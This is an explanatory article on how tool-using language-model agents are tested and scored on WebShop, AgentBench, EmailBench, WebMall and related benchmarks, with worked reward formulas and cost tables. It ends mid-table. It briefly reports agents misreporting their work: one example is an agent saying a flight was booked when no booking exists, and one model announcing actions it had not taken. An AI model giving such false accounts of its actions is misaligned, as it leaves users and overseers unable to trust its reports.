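# Testing tool-using language-model agents on WebShop, AgentBench, email and operating-system tasks: what success rates leave out

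## What is a tool-using agent, and how is it tested?

A tool-using agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result, until it declares the task finished or the surrounding software stops it. The actions are requests to something outside the model, such as a shop's search page, a mailbox or the command line of a Linux machine. This lets an agent issue a refund rather than just explain how refunds work, as a chatbot would. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of the field, describes such a system as a controller that turns a person's intent into procedures.

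*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set out the usual form of the loop. Until then, researchers had mostly studied separately a model's written reasoning and its ability to act. In ReAct, the model writes a short thought, takes an action, reads the resulting observation, and repeats. A thought only adds text for the model to read before its next choice, such as a note on which part of the job remains, and changes nothing outside the model.

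### Filing one email

A tool-using agent might be asked to "file the unread message from Sally Beck in the Archive folder." This task is invented, but the tools for it come from *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026), which gave them to agents working in a simulated office mailbox.

The attempt starts when software sends the model standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with two tool calls, which are structured requests for the software to carry out. It calls `messages_list` with a filter for unread mail and `folders_getByName` with the name "Archive". The software adds the results to the conversation, giving the model a list of unread messages with their identifiers and the folder's identifier. The model picks out Beck's message and calls `messages_move` with the two identifiers. The mailbox confirms the move, and the model replies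 with only a sentence saying that the message is in Archive. EmailBench ends the loop the first time the model returns no tool call, and the text becomes the final answer.

This example illustrates most of the vocabulary of agent testing. The *environment* is the simulated mailbox. The *harness* is the software that supplies the instructions, passes on the requests and stores the conversation. A *tool call* is a single request to the mailbox, and the *trajectory* is the complete record of the attempt's actions and observations, in order. After the attempt, a program called the *checker* tests whether the message is in the right place in the mailbox.

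Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests "an agent" is testing a model and a harness together. For that reason, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran all 27 models in their benchmark, TAE-Bench, through one fixed harness with the same 27 tools (*Beyond Task Success*).

The length of a run is harder to define. A *step* is one action and its observation, but papers differ on what they count as an action. Some count tool calls. Others count *generation rounds*, meaning calls to the model, each of which may produce no tool call, one or several. The two counts happened to match in the Archive job, which took three tool calls and three rounds. An agent that asked for the folder only after reading the message list would have made the same three calls in four rounds. On longer jobs the counts diverge. In one run that Singh and colleagues recorded, an agent built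 a small tree of project folders and sorted mail into it with ten calls in five rounds. The choice of unit can also change which agent appears to take fewer steps, as in a TAE-Bench task that asks for an audit of 32 receipts. GPT-6.1 Sol merged the receipts into four sheets and used 14 calls in 12 rounds, while GPT-6.1 Terra sent 32 separate text-recognition requests in two rounds and used 50 calls in 9 rounds overall. Both got the answer right.

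An agent can also keep going indefinitely, so tests set a *step limit*, which is 15 rounds in EmailBench. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), an early test of language models across eight environments, separately labels attempts that run out of turns or fall into repetition as "Task Limit Exceeded".

### What the attempt used up

Models read and write text in units called *tokens*, typically a word or a piece of one, and providers usually charge by the token. A model does not retain the previous round, so the harness has to resend the conversation so far each time. Suppose the instructions, tool list and request come to 4,000 tokens, and the two listings add 1,900. Including the model's own short outputs, the three rounds of the Archive job would then use roughly 4,000, 6,000 and 6,100 tokens of input. The total is about 16,100 input tokens, although the conversation is only about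 6,000 tokens long. At an illustrative price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with 200 tokens of output, the attempt would cost about 3.4 cents.

Real bills are more complicated because providers often store the repeated part of a conversation and charge less for rereading it. Liu, Tan and colleagues therefore keep five separate token counts for each run: new input, text read from storage, text written to storage, output, and the hidden reasoning that some models produce before they answer. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that token counts are not comparable across models or providers, and that costs should be reported in dollars instead. Below, *cost per task* means the average amount spent on model calls per attempt. Dividing total spending by the number of successes gives a figure that is often much larger. For example, an agent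 that costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time costs 20 cents per success.

*Latency* is the time from giving the agent its instruction to the end of its attempt. The folder-sorting run above took 35 seconds. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates this end-to-end time from the delay before the first token appears. That delay matters to somebody watching a reply arrive on a screen, but end-to-end time is usually the relevant measure for an agent tidying a mailbox.

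### Why fixed questions are not enough

Before agents, most tests of language models were lists of questions with known answers. Every model got the same questions, and a script checked its outputs against the answers. Mohammadi and colleagues liken this to examining an engine, and testing an agent to driving the whole car in various conditions.

An agent's later inputs depend on its earlier choices, so testers cannot write them all out in advance. Had the agent in the example searched for "Beck" instead of listing unread mail, it would have received a different list, one that included already-read messages, and faced a different decision. EmailBench offers 46 tools, many of which accept free text, so there are too many possible second observations to list. Early mistakes also carry forward. An agent that picks up the wrong folder identifier can make every later call correctly and still file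 the message in the wrong place. A list of questions cannot produce this failure, because each question starts afresh.

Interactive tests can require many model calls per problem. The AgentBench test set has 1,091 problems but needs around 13,000 calls, and its designers chose that size to keep the number of calls near that of MMLU, a well-known question-and-answer test.

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, made the case for interactive tests in terms of scale. Static datasets offered realistic language and no interaction. Games offered interaction with a narrow range of language. Earlier work that let models browse the web relied on people to judge the results. They wanted an environment with realistic text in which a program could compute the feedback, and built a simulated online shop. To describe it they used a formalism from reinforcement learning, the partially observable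 Markov decision process, and AgentBench later adopted the same six parts:

$$(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{U}, \mathcal{O}), \qquad \mathcal{T}: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A} \to \mathcal{S}, \qquad \mathcal{R}: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A} \to [0, 1]$$

In the mailbox, a state in $\mathcal{S}$ is the whole condition of the system at one moment, down to every message, folder and read-flag. $\mathcal{A}$ holds the actions open to the agent. The transition function $\mathcal{T}$ gives the state that follows when the agent takes a certain action in a certain state: after the move, Beck's message is in Archive. $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of instructions a user might give, and $\mathcal{O}$ the set of observations the agent might receive. The reward function $\mathcal{R}$ assigns a score between 0 and 1. (The ranges written for $\mathcal{T}$ and $\mathcal{R}$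 are WebShop's.)

"Partially observable" means that the agent sees only the part of the state it asked for, such as a list of unread messages, and has to infer the rest. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the mailbox got into that state. Each observation shows only part of the state, so the agent also needs the earlier ones, and the harness keeps resending the conversation to supply them.

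In WebShop, the agent receives a single reward at the end, when it presses "Buy", so a purchase after five clicks earns the same reward as the same purchase after fifty. A designer could instead subtract a small penalty for each step within the same formalism.

### Scoring the end state

The commonest summary of an agent's results is its *success rate*, the share of tasks that the checker accepts as fully done. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it as

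$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{goal } i \text{ achieved}]$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks and the bracketed term is 1 if the agent reached the goal and 0 otherwise. An agent told to file three messages that files two of them gets 0. *Partial credit* would give it something, perhaps two thirds. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components, on the grounds that a support agent which identifies the problem and verifies the customer, but fails to process the refund, is meaningfully better than one that fails at once. The argument against is that the customer still has no refund. TAE-Bench gives no partial credit in its accuracy figure; WebShop reports both the average reward and the share of purchases that earn the full reward.

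A success rate averages over differences between tasks and over chance variation between runs of the same task. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Agent Evaluation*, a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, cites an old result from τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers. GPT-4 succeeded on about 61% of single attempts but succeeded eight times out of eight on only about 25% of tasks. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it and the attempts independent, the second figure would have been about 2%. So GPT-4 must have passed some tasks nearly every time and others seldom, and the 61% average does not show this difference.

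The checker should verify the outcome itself, because an agent may report "Your flight has been booked" when no booking exists. Anthropic gives the example of looking for the reservation in the airline's database. WebArena, a test built on simulated websites, likewise checks that an order exists, not just that a confirmation page appeared.

One reason checks of this kind became standard is that human graders are slow and expensive. A program can inspect a database quickly and cheaply, and it gives the same result each time.

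The other is that a check of the end state does not depend on how the agent got there. Test designers can instead specify one correct sequence of tool calls and count every departure from it as an error. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) does this for one of its measures, comparing each tool the agent picks with the next one in a reference chain, and acknowledges that the method may penalise valid alternatives. Such alternatives are common. An agent can find Beck's message by listing unread mail or by searching for her name, and can move it with `messages_move` or with a batch command. To get the total off a photographed receipt, an agent in TAE-Bench can look at the image, run text recognition or write a script. Anthropic reports that tests requiring particular tool calls in a particular order proved too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate.

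An end-state check seems a sensible default, but it discards whatever the agent's route would have revealed. Suppose one agent files Beck's message in three calls. A second opens all fifty messages in the inbox, moves the wrong one, moves it back, and then files the right one. The final mailbox is the same, so both agents score 1. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark of ride-booking tasks, says that success-only measures "collapse every successful trajectory to the same binary outcome".

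Current models can also differ this much. TAE-Bench includes 43 harder tasks in which the agent has to work out its own strategy. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each solve 28 of them. Astra averages 26.2 tool calls and 934,000 tokens per task, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro averages 62.4 calls and 4.85 million tokens. The comparison is rough because the averages include failed attempts, the two models may not have solved the same 28 tasks, and companies count tokens differently. If two agents with the same success rate can differ this much in steps and tokens, and perhaps in money and time, what can someone choosing between them conclude from the rate?

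An evaluation can also report tool calls and time per task, but these figures need as much care as the success rate. In EmailBench, the configurations labelled GPT-5.2 and o3 pass 47 and 46 of 206 tasks. GPT-5.2 averages 1.86 tool calls and 16 seconds per task, against 6.51 calls and 67 seconds for o3. GPT-5.2's average number of calls is low partly because it made no tool call in 71 of its failures. On the tasks that each configuration passed, GPT-5.2 averages 3.34 calls and o3 averages 4.63.

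## How does WebShop score a purchase, and what does the score ignore?

WebShop is convenient for seeing what an outcome score leaves out, because its scoring rule fits on one line and Yao and colleagues published statistics on their agents' trajectories alongside the scores. To build the shop, they collected 1,181,436 products from Amazon in five categories: fashion, makeup, electronics, furniture and food. They then showed crowd workers one product at a time and paid them 15 cents to write a request for it without copying the whole title. This produced 12,087 instructions, averaging about 16 words each. The test set contains 500 of them.

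The shop has four types of page. An agent types a query on the search page, sees products on a results page, opens one on an item page, and can read more about it on an item-detail page. The agent can either search, which works only on the search page, or choose a button, such as a product title, a size, "Back to Search" or "Buy".

The search engine matches words and shows 50 products, ten to a page. Using the whole instruction as the query brings up the original product on the first page about a third of the time. More than half the time, the product is not among the 50.

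### From purchase to reward

Choosing "Buy" ends the attempt, and a program computes the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \times \frac{a + o + p}{A + O + 1}$$

The fraction is the share of the user's requirements that the purchase meets:

- $A$ is the number of attributes in the request, such as "waterproof", and $a$ is how many of them the purchased product has. Yao and colleagues extracted 670 such phrases from product text and attached them to products as hidden labels, so the agent has to infer them from the page.
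- $O$ is the number of options in the request, such as a colour or size, which the agent selects by clicking, and $o$ is how many of them it got right.
- $p$ is 1 if the price is within the user's limit and 0 otherwise. The 1 below the line counts that limit as one more requirement.

The factor $r_{\text{type}}$ takes one of four values (0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1), depending on how well the purchase matches the original product's category and title. Without it, an agent could earn points for buying butter when the user wanted plant-based meat, because both may be "cruelty-free", "non-GMO" and available in packs of two.

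One of the paper's instructions is to buy a black-and-blue sneaker that is good in the rain, has puffy soles and costs less than $90. The hidden attributes are "waterproof" and "soft sole", the one option is the colour, and the price limit is the fourth requirement. Suppose the agent buys a red, waterproof, soft-soled sneaker for $70. The type is right and the sneaker meets three of the four requirements, so the reward is $1 \times (2 + 0 + 1)/4 = 3/4$.

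WebShop's *task score* is 100 times the average reward, while its success rate counts only rewards of exactly 1. The red sneaker therefore counts as 75 in the task score but as 0 in the success rate.

The reward formula has no term for steps, time or the cost of running the agent. The only price it includes is the shoe's, and a $30 pair earns the same reward as an $89 pair. An agent can also earn full reward without buying the product that the instruction was based on. For example, many different red shirts can earn full reward if the instruction asks only for a red shirt.

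Yao and colleagues checked the rule by rescoring 200 human purchases by hand, half from average workers and half from the best workers. The program was too strict because it looks for exact words. For example, it gives no credit for "easy carry" when the request calls for "lightweight". This lowered the average workers' score only slightly, from 76.3 by hand to 74.9, but lowered the best workers' score from 89.9 to 81.5. As a result, the gap between the two groups shrank from 13.6 points to 6.6.

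### What the 2022 trajectories showed

Yao and colleagues first trained an agent to imitate 1,012 human shopping sessions. One small language model wrote the search queries and another chose which buttons to click. They then trained the second model further by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by trial and error to earn more reward. The option score below is the percentage of requested options that the shopper got right.

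| Shopper | Task score | Success rate | Option score | Average pages visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 59.9 | 29.1% | 45.2 | 9.4 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% | 38.9 | 4.8 |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% | 73.9 | 11.3 |

(The paper gives the length after reinforcement learning as 4.8 in one place and 4.5 in another.)

Reinforcement learning raised the task score slightly, left the success rate about level, and halved the average trajectory length. The agent ran fewer searches and opened fewer products. It did better on attributes, type and price, but worse on options. Yao and colleagues describe this as becoming more "greedy" and less "exploratory". The training objective included a discount factor, which can make later rewards worth less, so the agent may have had some incentive to buy early even though the score itself doesn't reward it.

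One test instruction is to buy white blackout shades measuring 66 inches by 66 inches. The reinforcement-learning agent searched, opened a product and bought it, earning a reward of 0.2 in three actions. A human shopper opened a product, went back, and searched again for "66 x 66 blackout shades", apparently having noticed how sellers write dimensions. The shopper then selected the size and type of shade and earned the full reward in eight actions.

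The reinforcement-learning agent looks efficient compared with the imitation agent, since it has nearly the same success rate and visits half as many pages. Compared with the experts, though, it seems to stop too soon, so its shorter trajectories shouldn't be read simply as efficiency. I would be cautious about the human figures, because the "experts" were the top seven of 13 trained crowd workers, whose individual success rates ranged from 10% to 69.5%. Impatience was also a common cause of human failures, with weaker workers buying the first item they opened after a single search.

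Yao and colleagues also tested whether the agents' main difficulty was searching or choosing. They wrote a program, the *choice oracle*, that had access to the hidden reward. Given one search query, it tried every product in the results with every combination of options, then bought whichever scored highest. With the instruction itself as the query, the oracle succeeded 85.4% of the time. A simple rule that made the same search and bought the first result succeeded 9.6% of the time. With the human experts' last queries, the oracle reached 87.8%, compared with 59.6% for the experts themselves. Choosing was therefore the main difficulty, although better queries still helped a little.

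The oracle needed hundreds or thousands of steps per purchase, but WebShop's two summary numbers don't reflect that work and would rank it above every other shopper in the paper. The comparison is unfair anyway, since the oracle knows the answers. The oracle must also have earned full reward with a different product in at least a third of tasks. It succeeded on 85.4% of them, although the original product is missing from the 50 results more than half the time when the instruction is the query.

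Yao and colleagues also ran the trained agents on the live Amazon site with 100 test instructions. The agents searched and opened products on the real site, but the software simulated the purchases. People averaged 815 seconds per episode and succeeded 65% of the time, while the agents took under 8 seconds and succeeded 25% to 27% of the time. That works out to about 21 minutes per successful purchase for a person and about half a minute for an agent. Whether the agent is the better shopper depends on how serious a wrong purchase is, because the agents got about three in four wrong.

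### Same name, different tests

AgentBench includes WebShop as one of its environments, and researchers still use WebShop in 2026 to test ways of improving an agent. In *SkillOS*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to write and revise a library of advice files based on an agent's past attempts. The agent retrieves relevant advice before each new task. The paper reports task score, success rate and number of steps, averaged over three runs on the 500 test instructions, with at most 30 turns per attempt.

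Two of their agents show why all three numbers are useful. With the advice library, agents built on Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3-32B both succeed on 16.5% of tasks, but the larger model has a higher task score (49.2 against 40.6) and takes fewer steps on average (15.9 against 19.4). Since every success scores 100, the failures must average about 39 for the larger model and 29 for the smaller. The larger model therefore comes closer to a correct purchase when it fails, a difference the success rate leaves out. An agent built on Gemini-2.5-Pro succeeds far more often, at 41.3%, yet its failures average only about 25. One possible reason is that it more often runs out of turns without buying anything, which would score zero.

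In *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (November 2026), Liu, He and colleagues wanted a model to absorb written shopping advice so that it would no longer need the advice in its instructions. They had Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, attempt 1,920 training tasks with the advice. They then removed the advice from the 567 attempts that earned full reward and trained the model on them. Before training, the model succeeded on 6.6% of test tasks without the advice and 30.6% with it. The most successful trained version reached 54.8% without the advice, with a task score of 71.6. For this version, a larger model had first rewritten the sentences that referred to the missing advice. The test used a catalogue of 1,000 products and 500 tasks, with at most 30 actions and one attempt per task. Because the model was small and specially trained, these results don't show what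 the strongest current models would score.

The two tests are too different for that 54.8%, set against the human experts' 59.6% from 2022, to show that a small model now shops almost as well as a person. A search that returns 50 products shows 5% of a 1,000-product catalogue, but only about 0.004% of the original one. This should make the right product much easier to find, although a small catalogue also contains fewer acceptable substitutes. The experts could also explore more. Their longest session covered 114 pages, which a limit of 30 actions would have cut short.

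Even papers from the same year set up WebShop differently. Liu, He and colleagues give the model all its earlier actions and observations, while Ouyang and colleagues give it only the last three. An agent that needs to return to a product it saw ten pages ago may be able to do so in the first setup but not in the second. Ouyang and colleagues also describe the full catalogue of 1.18 million products but run the environment with the settings of an earlier project, GiGPO, so readers have to check that project to learn how many products the agents searched. Without any advice or training, Ouyang and colleagues' Qwen3-8B agent succeeds on 9.8% of tasks, compared with 6.6% for the newer Qwen3.5-9B in the paper by Liu, He and colleagues. Because the setups differ, I would be reluctant to read that gap as evidence about the models.

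Success rates are also less precise when measured on fewer tasks. At a success rate of 40%, the 95% margin of error from chance alone is about ±4 percentage points on 500 tasks, ±7 on 200 and ±14 on 50. Even with the full 500, Liu, He and colleagues found a difference of 3.8 points between two ways of training the 9B model that chance could explain, since its 95% interval ran from −0.8 to +8.6.

### Several shops, and a bill at the end

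Newer shopping tests record more of what happens before checkout. *WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) has four simulated electronics shops with 4,421 offers and 91 tasks. Many of the tasks require comparing the shops, for example to find the cheapest offer for a certain phone. An agent has up to 50 steps, and it completes a search task only if it returns every correct offer and no others.

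The current version of the benchmark compares eight agents built on two models from early 2026. Some read a text outline of each page (its *accessibility tree*), some see a screenshot, some get both, and some read the outline and keep notes between steps. In the table, the middle four columns are per-task averages over the whole benchmark, and the last column covers only the tasks that require finding the cheapest product.

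| Model and input | Steps | Input tokens | Time | Cost | Cheapest-product tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, outline | 25.1 | 148,250 | 128 s | $0.40 | 54% |
| GPT-5.4, outline and notes | 23.3 | 187,156 | 165 s | $0.56 | 63% |
| GPT-5.4, outline and screenshot | 23.4 | 162,041 | 141 s | $0.44 | 43% |
| GPT-5.4, screenshot | 31.4 | 119,866 | 166 s | $0.34 | 37% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus, outline | 27.0 | 242,900 | 234 s | $0.09 | 54% |
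| Qwen 3.6 Plus, outline and notes | 27.1 | 319,728 | 321 s | $0.12 | 54% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus, outline and screenshot | 29.8 | 258,221 | 241 s | $0.09 | 17% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus, screenshot | 49.2 | 192,212 | 381 s | $0.07 | 3% |

With the outline alone, GPT-5.4 and Qwen complete the same share of cheapest-product tasks and take a similar number of steps. Qwen costs less than a quarter as much but takes nearly twice as long, so it is probably the better choice for checking prices overnight, but not for someone waiting at a screen. But on vague requests, such as one for a compact keyboard suited to remote work, GPT-5.4 completes 64% and Qwen 38%.

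Qwen with screenshots alone is the cheapest agent in the table and also the worst. It costs 7 cents per task because screenshots take few tokens and Qwen's tokens are cheap, but it completes almost nothing. Peeters and colleagues found from its trajectories that it repeatedly clicked on elements that were invisible or no longer there, often until it ran out of steps. The screenshot-only GPT-5.4 agent uses the fewest input tokens of any agent but the most steps of the four GPT-5.4 agents, so whether it looks economical depends on whether one counts tokens or steps.

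### Checking individual actions

Averages like these still do not show which actions were mistakes. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, designed a shop where those actions can be identified. A language model plays a customer with a hidden shopping list drawn from a catalogue of 10,000 products. The customer mentions items gradually, on a schedule that the software fixes before the conversation starts, and the software can reconstruct the cart after every change.

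The checker can use the schedule to judge a search by what the agent could have known at the time. If the customer first mentions batteries in the ninth turn, the checker does not count a search in the second turn as a failure to find batteries. The cart record distinguishes other kinds of failure. A final cart can show that an item is missing or that the agent bought too much, but not whether the conversation ended because the turns ran out or the customer gave up.

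Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde ran eight open-weight models through 160 conversations each. On the general shopping tasks, the share of carts that exactly matched the list ranged from 30% to 57%. Qwen3-30B made the fewest tool calls, at 15.4 per conversation, and had the lowest success rate. In 63% of trials it used up its turns without doing enough to fill the cart, and it announced actions it had not taken more often than any other agent. Qwen3.5-35B made the most calls, at 44.1. It found more of the wanted items than any other agent, but also added items the customer did not want. A developer would need to fix different things in these two agents, and counting calls without checking the carts could make Qwen3-30B seem efficient.

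Gemma4-26B succeeded on 27% of "light exploration" tasks but 53% of the supposedly harder "complex" ones, which allow more turns per item. The records show that it made about one call per turn on the lighter tasks and ran out of turns in 22 of 33 trials. On the complex tasks, it made about two calls per turn and ran out in only 1 of 17. Its low success rate on the lighter tasks therefore seems to owe much to its pace and the turn limit, rather than to the difficulty of the shopping.

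This extra detail depends on a rather artificial customer. The model playing the customer has the hidden list and sometimes reveals a product's exact name after a failed search, which can help an agent that searches badly to succeed. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also predicts which tool calls the agent should make and serves as the main judge of conversation quality, and the researchers have not calibrated its judgments against human ones. The test also has only one correct cart, so it cannot represent a customer who would have been happy with something else, whereas WebShop gives full reward to any product that meets the stated requirements.

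## How do AgentBench and operating-system tests decide that a task is done?

WebShop can score every purchase with one formula because every task ends with a click on "Buy". Most computer work has no standard ending. An agent may have to report a number, change the permissions on a folder or leave a finished spreadsheet on the desktop, and each of these needs its own check. AgentBench (Liu et al., 2023) tests agents in eight environments and combines the results into a single score.

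| Environment | What the agent does | Metric | Expected turns | Average of all models | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Runs commands on a Linux machine | Success rate | 8 | 10.8 | 42.4 |
| Database | Reads or edits tables with SQL commands | Success rate | 5 | 13.0 | 32.0 |
| Knowledge graph | Answers questions from a large store of linked facts | F1 | 15 | 13.9 | 58.8 |
| Card game | Plays against a simple program | Win rate | 30 | 12.0 | 74.5 |
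| Puzzles | Works out a strange story by asking yes-or-no questions | Share of the story recovered | 25 | 3.5 | 16.6 |
| Household | Does chores in a text game | Success rate | 35 | 13.0 | 78.0 |
| Web shopping | Buys products in WebShop | Average reward | 5 | 30.7 | 61.1 |
| Web browsing | Clicks and types on web pages | Share of correct steps | 10 | 11.6 | 29.0 |

Only three of AgentBench's eight metrics are success rates. The others include WebShop's average reward, used for the shopping task, and F1, which rises when an agent finds right answers and falls when it adds wrong ones. A turn here is one reply from the model and the environment's response to it.

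The expected turns are estimates. In the operating-system and knowledge-graph environments, they equal the turn limit, so they are a poor guide to how long attempts actually took.

### From eight results to one score

A plain average of the eight results would mostly reflect the environments where every model scores well, above all shopping. Liu and colleagues therefore divided each model's result in an environment by the average result of all 27 models there, and then averaged the eight ratios:

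$$\text{overall score} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{e=1}^{8} \frac{s_e}{\bar{s}_e}$$

Here $s_e$ is the model's result in environment $e$, and $\bar{s}_e$ is the average result across all the models. On the operating system, GPT-4's ratio is 42.4/10.8, or about 3.93, meaning it scored almost four times the average. In shopping, its ratio is 61.1/30.7, or about 1.99. Its eight ratios average 4.01, the highest overall score in the paper, followed by Claude 2's 2.49.

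Because of this division, a point counts for more in an environment where most models did badly. One extra point in the puzzles adds nearly nine times as much to the overall score as one in shopping. An agent that scored 100 in every environment would have an overall score of about 10.1, and more than a third of that would come from the puzzles.

The weighting can change the ranking. Google's chat-bison-001 has a slightly higher plain average than Anthropic's Claude Instant (20.5 against 19.7), but Claude Instant has the higher overall score (1.60 against 1.39). Claude Instant leads because of the puzzles, where it scored 12.6 and chat-bison scored 4.4. Without the puzzles, chat-bison would be ahead under the weighted method too.

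The weights also depend on which models were tested. Nineteen of the 27 were open models from 2023, and many of them scored at or near zero in the harder environments. Stronger models would have raised those averages and probably reduced the influence of the puzzles. Liu and colleagues kept the averages fixed so that researchers could compare later models with the original ones. GPT-4's score of 4.01 is therefore about four times the average for this group of 2023 models, and it can't be converted into a share of tasks completed.

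All these scores are now out of date as a guide to what agents can do. The main results also omit token use, monetary cost and time.

### Counting the files in one directory

The operating-system environment has 144 test problems. Each attempt runs in a new Docker container, a disposable, isolated Linux system. A setup script adds whatever the problem needs, such as users or files. In each turn, the agent either runs commands in bash, a standard Linux command line, or ends the attempt. If the problem is a question, the agent ends by submitting an answer; otherwise, it ends by announcing that it has finished. An agent that exceeds eight turns fails.

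In a worked example in the paper's appendix, the agent has to count the files in the directory `/etc`. It first runs `ls /etc`, but the software cuts off the output because it is too long. The agent then runs `ls -1 /etc | wc -l`, which prints one entry per line and counts the lines. The result is 220, which the agent submits as its answer on its third turn.

A chain of checking scripts then decides whether the attempt succeeded. Each script receives the agent's answer and the outputs of the scripts before it:

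$$o_k = f_k(o_0, o_1, \ldots, o_{k-1})$$

Here $o_0$ is the agent's answer, $f_k$ is the $k$-th script and $o_k$ is its output. The attempt succeeds only if every script exits with code 0, the usual signal that a program ended without an error. If the problem is a question, one script might work out the right number and the next might compare it with the agent's answer. Another problem asks the agent to make all the files in a directory read-only except the user's own, and a script can check the permissions directly, regardless of what the agent reports.

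An agent that guessed 220 would also pass. If the reference answer is wrong, the check can reject a correct answer. The command in the example counts subdirectories as well as files, so a more careful agent could submit a smaller number and fail if the reference answer were 220.

People wrote or collected about half of the problems, many of them based on popular questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. GPT-4 generated most of the rest, and Liu and colleagues kept only those whose reference solution passed the checking scripts. This filter did not test whether the scripts reject incorrect solutions. GPT-4 may also have had some advantage on problems it had written.

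### How the attempts ended

Liu and colleagues also recorded why each attempt stopped. An *invalid format* is a reply that does not follow the required layout, and an *invalid action* is a reply that follows the layout but names an action that is not available in the environment. The figures below are percentages of attempts.

| Environment | Completed | Invalid format | Invalid action | Turn limit or repetition | Conversation too long for the model |
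|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 75.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 23.9 | 0.1 |
| Database | 37.9 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 0.7 |
| Knowledge graph | 30.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.9 | 2.0 |
| Card game | 51.2 | 38.5 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Puzzles | 14.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.5 | 3.5 |
| Household | 13.1 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 22.1 | 0.7 |
| Web shopping | 54.9 | 17.2 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 0.0 |
| Web browsing | 56.6 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 35.0 | 0.0 |

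An attempt counts as "completed" if it ended normally, whether or not the agent succeeded. In the operating-system tests, 75% of attempts were completed, but the average success rate was 10.8%, so about six in seven completed attempts must have ended with a wrong answer or a wrong system state.

The database and household environments have the same average success rate, 13.0%, but agents failed for different reasons. More than half of the database attempts ended because of a badly formatted reply, while nearly two thirds of the household attempts ended because the agent chose an unavailable action. The database environment allowed no retry after a badly formatted reply, so some of those failures reflect the strictness of the test. Allowing one retry might fix many of them, but it would do little for an agent that keeps trying to use objects that are not in the room.

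This is an early and fairly coarse example of measuring what agents did as well as what they achieved. The turn-limit column combines agents that were making slow progress with agents that were repeating themselves, and the table doesn't include turn counts for attempts that ended normally.

### Credit for getting partway

Success rates separate agents poorly when nearly all of them fail. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, addressed this with a *progress rate*, a form of partial credit. For example, they divided the task of putting a clean egg in a microwave into four subgoals: open the fridge, take the egg, wash it, and put it in the microwave. Opening the fridge raises the progress rate from 0 to 0.25. The general formula is

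$$r_t = \max_{0 \le i \le t} \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(s_i, g_k)$$

where $K$ is the number of subgoals, $s_i$ is the state after $i$ steps, and $f$ is 1 if that state matches subgoal $g_k$ and 0 otherwise. Where a program can compare the present state with the goal directly, as with a spreadsheet, the score is their similarity instead. Because the formula takes the maximum so far, progress never falls. An agent that takes the egg out and then puts it back keeps its 0.5.

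Two weak models of the time, Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b, succeeded on 2.1% and 3.9% of tasks, but their progress rates were further apart, at 18.9% and 24.6%. The two measures can also rank agents differently. CodeLlama-34b had a lower success rate than the smaller CodeLlama-13b (7.6% against 10.0%) but a higher progress rate (30.0% against 25.8%). Ma and colleagues attribute this partly to the larger model often failing to issue the final "finish" action in tool-using tasks. That may be a minor fault if a person is watching, but it is more serious if other software is waiting for the signal.

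To check the measure, four of the paper's authors rated 60 trajectories from each of eight tasks without seeing the automatic scores. Their ratings correlated with the progress rate at above 0.95 on every task. This is strong agreement, although the raters had helped develop the measure they were checking. The method also relies on subgoals that people write by hand. Ma and colleagues edited about 5% of the problems so that each had a single sequence of subgoals, which would be hard to do for office work that people can complete in several ways.

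The progress rate gives more information about failures, but it still measures only how much of the task the agent completes. An agent that goes straight to the fridge and one that searches every cupboard first both finish with a progress rate of 1. Ma and colleagues separately plotted progress against the number of steps. Most open-weight models stopped making progress after about six steps, while GPT-4 continued to make progress for 30 steps on the household tasks.

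### Does training teach the task or the interface?

Two agents with the same success rate can also differ in how well they handle a small change to the environment. Developers often improve an agent by recording a stronger model's trajectories and training a smaller model to reproduce them. The smaller model may learn what each action does, or only that the word "click" tends to come next. Both work equally well as long as the test uses the same words as the training data.

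Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, using 16 environments from AgentBench and a similar collection called AgentGym. They renamed the actions but didn't change the tasks, what the actions did or how they were described. One version used synonyms, such as "press" for "click", and another used meaningless symbols.

AgentLM-14B, a model trained on AgentBench trajectories, scored 61.2 in WebShop with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. GPT-3.5 rose from 46.0 to 56.4 with synonyms and 50.5 with symbols. On the operating-system tasks, AgentLM-14B fell from 14.6 to about 7 with either change, while GPT-3.5 rose from 34.0 to 34.7 with synonyms and 43.8 with symbols.

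These models differ in many ways besides their training, so a comparison of the same model before and after training is more informative. Gu and colleagues trained several open models on AgentGym trajectories. The results for Qwen3-8B in three environments were:

| Environment | Training | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
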